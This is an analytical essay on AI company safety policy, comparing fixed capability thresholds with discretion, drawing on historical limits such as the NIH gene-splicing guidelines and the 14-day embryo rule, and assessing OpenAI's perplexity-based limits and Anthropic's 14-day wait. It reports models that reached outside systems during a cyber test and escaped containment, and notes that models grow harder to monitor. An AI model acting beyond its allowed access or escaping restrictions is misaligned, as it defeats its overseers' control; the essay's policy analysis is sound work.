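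Staff restrained Anthropic in the case Karnofsky described earlier, when colleagues objected to weakening the classifiers. It is less clear that they could do so when the stakes are highest. The critic of the insider footnote doubted that ordinary employees have much influence over such decisions, and thought any loosely worded standard would come down to what a couple of senior people found reasonable. Another critic expected employees not to notice a lapse, because a change that outsiders see as cutting corners would feel like a necessary update to the people making it. Outsiders can easily see that one company's report is vaguer than another's, but they can't see the evidence that either company left out.

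Karnofsky also replies that strict promises fail with every kind of company. They distort the planning of a company that sincerely wants to reduce risk, and a company that made them only to look good will drop them as soon as they matter. This reply misses the company that the self-interest argument is mainly about, which sincerely wants to reduce risk but judges badly under pressure. Such a company can't rely on its own judgment at the moment of decision, but it cares about breaking its word, so a promise has some influence on it. Karnofsky's own evidence suggests that fear of embarrassment influences a company like this.

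### When the bias moves to the measurement

A fixed threshold doesn't end motivated reasoning. A company that can't change the rule can still choose the test, decide how hard to push the model to perform its best, or find fault with a bad result. Karnofsky felt pressure to declare models below a threshold because the rule's consequences were too strict, and a looser rule would have reduced that pressure. Anyone who prefers fixed rules because people are biased has to explain why the bias would do less harm in testing than in revising the rule.

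Outsiders can sometimes check a measurement. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which scored above them on cyberattack tests, and the final framework of August left them out. Observers could notice this without access to xAI because they could compare the test results with the thresholds. If the draft had used only the phrase "meaningful uplift", they would have had no number to compare the results with. The thresholds didn't prevent the release, though, and since they were only in a draft, xAI could say that it had never adopted them.

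A fixed threshold is more useful if outsiders can repeat the measurement, which is easier for cyberattack risks than for biological ones. If only the company can run the test, an exact threshold may just make a biased judgment look precise.

### Stopping without a fixed trigger

Supporters of flexibility can also point out that developers have held back when no written threshold required it. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026. It then shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model from November to January. If executives reliably judged risks in whatever way suited the business, they presumably would not have done any of this.

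In the toy model, however, biased executives still stop, though late, because they set the threshold two points too high. A company's decision to stop therefore shows only that any bias has limits. To show that judgment works as well as a good rule, a company would have to stop at about the right time, on evidence it could have explained away.

OpenAI's pauses mostly fail that test because they followed events that nobody could explain away. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) traces the August measures to an unreleased model that had reached outside systems during a cyber test, and the September halt also followed a containment failure. Motivated reasoning depends on unclear evidence, and a break-in at another company is hard to interpret in a more favorable way.

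The September halt does support discretion in another way. OpenAI's thresholds measure what a model can do, whereas the problem was that a model had escaped its restrictions. A company that followed only its thresholds could have kept training. But discretion helped only after the failure, and a containment rule written in advance could have required the same halt.

Pressure from staff and the public also played a part. After the summer's incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and that some in the industry saw their training pauses as a direct result. Fortune also described the two companies as competing to look the most attentive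 to safety without slowing down so much that customers would leave. This supports Karnofsky's view that employees can influence a company. It also means that pausing had become good for business, at least for a few weeks, so the pauses are weaker evidence of what the companies would do when it isn't.

Anthropic's six-week delay best supports the reply, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He also wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He announced them 11 days after the company's stock market debut, when its value had fallen from a first-day peak of $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion. Mathur reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000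 security problems in its own systems.

Anthropic still sets the standard and judges its own work. Amodei wrote that the delay would last longer if the company was unhappy with its progress in January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Outsiders can check whether training starts in January, but not whether the company ought to have been satisfied. Smaller research projects also continued, and on November 9 Anthropic had announced new versions of its Fable and Mythos models. It held back the general release of some other advanced models because they fell short of what it considered necessary for systems that capable, so it was applying some standard, though it decided for itself whether the models met it.

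No one can count the times a company considered a delay and decided against it, because companies announce the pauses they take and have no reason to announce the ones they reject. A list of voluntary pauses is therefore as one-sided as a list of broken thresholds, and supporters of flexibility can't use it to show how often judgment leads to the right decision.

In the same essay, Amodei said that voluntary commitments by individual companies were not sufficient, so he was not presenting his own company's conduct as proof that discretion is enough. He called for a law that would stop developers from training or releasing models past specified thresholds without matching safeguards. His main reason was that one company ignoring the standards could endanger the public, so he wasn't necessarily doubting his own judgment.

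Amodei also adopted one fixed limit for Anthropic. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. The limit is an experiment, and he said the company might lengthen it. He proposed that the law start with 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater abilities, which is four to six times as long as Anthropic's own limit. Anthropic's rivals remain free to skip the wait, so its shorter period may be a sensible allowance for competition, or the company may be going easy on itself. It is hard to tell which from outside, since both would lead it to choose a short period.

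## Whether an early limit can be corrected without being discredited

According to the misplacement argument, a company with a badly placed threshold can either keep it or drop it, and both do harm. But the company might instead be able to correct the threshold without losing people's trust. If companies can usually do that, writing thresholds early is much less risky than the argument implies.

The AI companies' record is too short to settle the question, but some other fields have had early limits for decades. US officials relaxed one such limit in steps. A limit on embryo research held for more than thirty years before scientists reopened the debate over it. The Bank of England replaced one of its limits within months, and European governments broke one of theirs.

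### Gene splicing in 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to give *E. coli* DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, and some colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Nobody had evidence either way. In 1974 Berg and ten others publicly asked scientists to put off the most worrying experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on how to resume. Their statement recommended starting with strict precautions and modifying them as methods improved and people understood the risks better.

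In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that its grantees had to follow. They ranked experiments by guessed danger and assigned each to one of four levels of laboratory containment, the highest being a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest viruses. Riskier experiments also had to use a strain of bacteria so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment altogether, and scientists who broke them could lose funding.

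In 1977, specialists in gut infections met and concluded that the standard laboratory strain could not become an epidemic germ. To test a bad case, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into the bacteria, inside a maximum-containment laboratory, and found that mice that ate the bacteria did not catch the virus. In December 1978 the government issued looser guidelines after a public hearing, and loosened them again in 1980 and afterward. By the early 1980s most routine experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

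The guidelines had critics on both sides. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the whole effort as a mistake. Others complained that the NIH was both promoting the research and policing it, with the advice of a committee made up mostly of scientists. The 1978 revision partly answered this complaint by enlarging the committee and adding members from outside biology, including some prominent opponents.

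The NIH kept enough trust to take on more responsibility. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none. When doctors wanted to try gene therapy on patients in the 1980s, the same committee reviewed their plans. The NIH could also still enforce its rules, and in 1981 it penalized Martin Cline, a Los Angeles doctor who had treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval. The 1976 rules were a false alarm by the standard of the toy model, but people still accepted the next set after the NIH loosened them.

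The outcome also depended partly on luck. Gene splicing turned out to be safer than its inventors had feared. If an accident had followed the 1978 revision, people would probably remember the revision as giving in to impatient scientists.

### Embryos after the fourteenth day

After the first birth from in vitro fertilization, in England in 1978, the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules for research on embryos. Its 1984 report recommended making it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization. A line of cells called the primitive streak appears at about that point, and soon afterward the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee acknowledged that no stage of development is uniquely important, but it thought the public needed a precise limit. Three of its sixteen members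 opposed all research on embryos.

Parliament put the 14-day limit on embryo research into law in 1990, and several other countries adopted it. Unlike an AI threshold, the limit was a compromise between moral views, so no experiment could show that it was in the wrong place. It also barely restricted scientists for three decades, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for that long.

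That changed in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, took work beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited research. It asked countries to hold public discussions rather than proposing a new limit, and said specialist committees could then consider individual projects if the public and the law supported them. British law did not change, but in November 2024 the country's fertility regulator proposed that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days.

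Some opponents argued that scientists had respected the 14-day limit only while they were unable to exceed it. Supporters replied that the balance had changed because scientists could now study the third and fourth weeks, when some birth defects and miscarriages begin. Both arguments may be right. The society's change did little visible damage, perhaps because the society had no power over the law. British scientists still had to stop at 14 days, so nobody had to trust the society's judgment.

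People can appear to be keeping a limit when it doesn't restrict anything they want to do. Scientists accepted the embryo limit for more than thirty years, but that was no evidence of whether they would still accept it once it got in their way. AI thresholds that no model has approached are untested in the same way.

### The Bank of England's 7 percent

By August 2013, British interest rates had been at 0.5 percent for more than four years. The Bank of England, under its new governor Mark Carney, wanted households and firms to borrow without fearing a sudden rise, so it announced that it would not raise rates at least until unemployment had fallen from 7.8 percent to 7 percent.

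The Bank attached three conditions that would cancel the promise. They concerned forecast inflation, the public's expectations of inflation and financial stability. The Bank also said that reaching 7 percent would lead its committee to reconsider rates, but would not automatically raise them.

The Bank's forecasts suggested that this would take about three years, but official figures published in January 2014 already put unemployment at 7.1 percent. The Bank had expected firms to meet rising demand by getting more out of their existing workers, but productivity stayed flat and firms hired people instead. Unemployment therefore fell faster than the economy recovered, which made it a poor guide to whether the economy could bear higher interest rates. In February 2014 the Bank replaced the single figure with a broader judgment about spare capacity and promised that any rate rises would be gradual.

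The Bank of England had kept its word, since it had promised only to reconsider rates, and it did not raise them until November 2017. Many people had nonetheless understood this as a promise about when rates would rise, and they found the new guidance vague. In June 2014, after Carney had hinted that rates might rise sooner than markets expected, a member of Parliament compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend". The complaint was about confusing signals, and markets still paid close attention to what the Bank said next.

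The mistake resembles what happened with training compute. In both cases, the indicator and the thing it stood for had moved together for years, then diverged soon after officials based a rule on the indicator.

### Europe's 3 percent

The countries that founded the euro agreed in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of national income. The figure was arbitrary at first. Guy Abeille, a French finance ministry official, later said that he and a colleague had come up with it in a hurry in 1981 because the government wanted a simple rule. By 1992 it had a rough justification. If an economy grows by 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, a deficit of 3 percent keeps debt steady at about 60 percent of income, which was roughly the European average.

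At Germany's urging, governments added a pact in 1997 that allowed fines of up to 0.5 percent of national income a year for countries that stayed over the limit. After growth slowed, Portugal was the first to exceed the limit, and it cut spending to get back under. Germany and France followed, and in November 2003 the European Commission asked the finance ministers to move both countries a step closer to fines. The ministers refused and suspended the procedure. Germany and France could not vote on their own cases, but each could vote on the other's.

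The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice, which in July 2004 annulled their decision to suspend the procedure. In 2005 governments reformed the pact. They kept the 3 percent figure but accepted more reasons for exceeding it and allowed more time to comply.

The reform may well have made economic sense, since cutting a deficit in a slump tends to make the slump worse. But governments wrote it after the two largest members had escaped penalties, so it looked like a way of legalizing what those two had done. Smaller countries that had made painful cuts were especially bitter. Over the next two decades, no government paid a fine for running too large a deficit.

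The open breach of the limit damaged trust among the governments that had kept it, but investors barely reacted. Euro countries could borrow at very similar rates until 2008, so either investors had never relied on the pact or they thought something else would protect them. This is a reason to be cautious about the credibility premise.

### Why some corrections held

| | Who could revise the limit | Had they announced that it would change? | Did the party wanting relief judge its own case? | What followed from crossing it |
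|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | The NIH, with public notice and an advisory committee | Yes | Partly, since many advisers did such research | Loss of funding |
| Embryos | Parliament in Britain, the society for its own guidelines | No | Not in law | Prosecution in Britain |
| Bank of England | The Bank's own committee | Partly, through the three conditions | Yes, but it had no money at stake | A review |
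| European deficits | The member governments | No | In effect, yes | A procedure that could end in a fine |

Saying in advance that the limits would be revised seems to have helped. When the NIH loosened its guidelines, it was doing what the scientists at Asilomar had recommended three years earlier. The European governments had presented their limit as permanent, so any change looked like a retreat.

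Calling a limit provisional and recording its revisions isn't enough by itself. OpenAI called its first framework a living document, and Anthropic logged every revision of its policy, but critics still accused both of backing away. When the NIH relaxed its rules, it could also cite published experiments that supported the change, and it relaxed them one category at a time, so a skeptic could dispute a particular step. In 2026 Anthropic replaced much of its policy at once and relied mostly on arguments about rivals and governments that no experiment could settle.

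Who judges the correction also matters. The European finance ministers were poor judges because each of them might need leniency later. The NIH's advisers also stood to gain from looser rules, yet most people found the outcome acceptable. The advisers were under less immediate pressure, since few of them had a finished product held back by the old rule when they voted, whereas France and Germany were already over the limit.

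Crossing the Bank's threshold led only to a review, so no one had to choose between imposing a harsh penalty and breaking a promise. A promise to hold a review is therefore easier to keep, but it also achieves less. The Bank's 7 percent was not a safeguard, because nothing had to stop when unemployment reached it.

The four cases are useful here because each ended differently, but they can't show how often each ending occurs. The features in the table also occur together. The two limits written to allow for change also involved the least conflict of interest over an immediate decision, so nobody can tell which feature affected the outcome. In all four cases, the correction gave somebody more freedom than the old limit had. None of them shows whether an institution can tighten an early limit as smoothly as it loosens one, which is what the public would need if an AI threshold turned out to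 be too high.

### What OpenAI proposed in November 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he suggested measuring progress toward those limits partly by perplexity. Eight days later, A News reported that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had backed the idea in a follow-up and called for "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people.

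Perplexity comes from the way language models work. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Testers give it text that it did not see in training and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is

−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

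A perfect predictor would score zero, so lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is customary, GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40 percent. A model that scored about 0.76, or 47 percent, began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years.

Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, where the typical probability reaches about 50 percent. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects that AI-assisted research could bring a rush of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027.

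OpenAI wants developers to show that they can reliably monitor their models before they cross the first limit, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, proposes that developers wait until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone", such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

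OpenAI has not proposed a number for the first limit, a body to decide whether a developer has met the milestone, or a penalty for a developer that proceeds without meeting it. It says that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment" and that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. No other developer had accepted a limit when Pachocki's essay came out, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*.

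OpenAI has avoided the European governments' mistake by announcing that its limits will change. But it gives two reasons for changing them, growing confidence in safety techniques and growing human capabilities, and both are reasons to raise a limit. It gives no condition for lowering one, such as models becoming dangerous at a lower score than developers had expected. A company could then describe any change as one it had promised.

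If the developers themselves enforce shared limits, they will be in much the same position as the finance ministers of 2003, because a developer that expects to need an extension next year has a reason to be generous to a rival that needs one now. An outside body could avoid this, but OpenAI would have to say which one and give it access to the models.

### Whether perplexity is the right thing to limit

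A limit on perplexity fixes one fault of limits on training compute. A developer that finds a way to reach the same perplexity with half the computation can train a stronger model under a compute limit, but not under a perplexity limit. A perplexity limit might also catch abilities that nobody has thought to test for, because it tracks general progress and would make developers stop and look whatever the new ability was. Existing thresholds cover only the dangers that a company has listed, and OpenAI's framework, for example, no longer rates persuasion.

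The main objection is that perplexity measures only pre-training. Pachocki himself lists this as one of its weaknesses, because reasoning at length greatly improves what a model can do without changing its score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although they came out almost three years apart. If developers had capped perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, they could still have built nearly everything that OpenAI released up to the end of 2025, including the reasoning models that led it to strengthen its safeguards against biological weapons.

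In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate the size of this gap using models whose weights anyone can download. He compared reasoning models built on base models with the same perplexity and measured how fast their scores on a broad index of ability had risen. They improved 52 percent as fast as the best open models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and the effect could be smaller because a cap would give every developer a strong motive to put its best people and most of its computing power into methods the cap doesn't cover.

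Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code. Microsoft got around this by testing its MAI-2 Base model, with OpenAI's permission, on the same data with the same tokens. It reported a score of 0.819, which it says is close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But other companies use different tokens, and they might not want the point at which they must stop to depend on tests on a rival's private code. Microsoft suggested measuring predictions per byte of text instead, on new shared test sets.

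The lowest possible score, or floor, is also unknown. Some text is unpredictable, so even an ideal model would score above zero. A model that improves from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only a fifth if the floor is 0.3. Pachocki expects smaller gains to mean larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. Danger could therefore increase much more between evenly spaced limits, such as 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, than their spacing suggests.

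An early limit may also be reached sooner than expected. The Bank of England chose a figure that it expected to reach in about three years and had to abandon it after six months. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026 than before, so developers who spend a year negotiating a first limit may find that their models have already passed it.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, and offers "an early outline" of a law that would slow it down. His proposals concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. He thinks AI cannot yet do this without people but may be able to soon.

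Under its own 14-day wait, Anthropic doesn't use a new frontier model for research on its successors. Mathur reports that staff may still use the model for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. A qualified agency could extend the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a collection of hostile reactions to the plan.

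A waiting period has an advantage over a capability threshold because nobody has to measure how dangerous a model is to apply it, though it can still be too short or too long. It also constrains development more as AI research speeds up. If each model helps to build the next, successive models must be at least one waiting period apart. A 14-day wait therefore allows at most 26 new models a year in such a chain, even if training takes no time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most four to six.

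In ordinary conditions, a company that goes without a new model for a while loses less than that amount of time, because it can keep using its older models. If the new model would double the speed of research, two weeks without it would set the company back by about one week.

Anthropic itself decides whether a model advances the frontier and what counts as safety work, though a better method for making models follow instructions usually makes them more useful too. Amodei wants the wait to give people time to study a new model, but it ends on a set date whether or not anyone has learned anything, and Anthropic has named no finding that would extend it. Under the NIH guidelines, by contrast, restrictions stayed in place until evidence justified removing them.

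Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei does not present Anthropic's voluntary steps as permanent commitments, so the company could shorten the wait without breaking a promise. This is honest, and probably wise after the reaction to its 2026 revision, but it means outsiders can't rely on the rule for long.

### Objections to putting the wait into law

A law would settle who judges, which Anthropic's experiment does not. Under Amodei's plan, government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine frontier models, and regulators could block training, internal use and public release. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. The law would also include capability thresholds, so legislators and regulators, rather than companies, would have to decide where to set them.

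Some critics think the wait is too short to matter. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, who called the proposed periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically. His objection has some support, since six generations a year, each built with the help of the one before, would be far faster than anything in the industry's history before 2026. Amodei could answer that the wait matters most if the alternative is a new generation every few weeks, and that an agency could lengthen it.

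Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to judging models case by case. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approval could become a formality that lets companies carry on. The history of the grey zone partly supports them, but their objection applies more to the testing and the thresholds than to the waiting period, which doesn't depend on a test.

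Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei's plan relies entirely on a regulator whom nobody checks. He also expects large companies to write rules that keep smaller ones out, although the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier. His worry about unchecked regulators resembles the old complaint about the NIH. The 1978 revision addressed that complaint by adding opponents to the committee and holding public hearings. Congress could require the same of an AI agency, but Amodei's plan doesn't specify the agency's makeup.

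A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. The ban would take decisions about the limit away from companies and any agency they might influence. Congress would still have to define when a system surpasses people, and it could revise or repeal the ban if a rival country went ahead.

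Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the outline but doubts that Anthropic will support it. He says the only federal bill the company has backed was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of his plan as possible one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.
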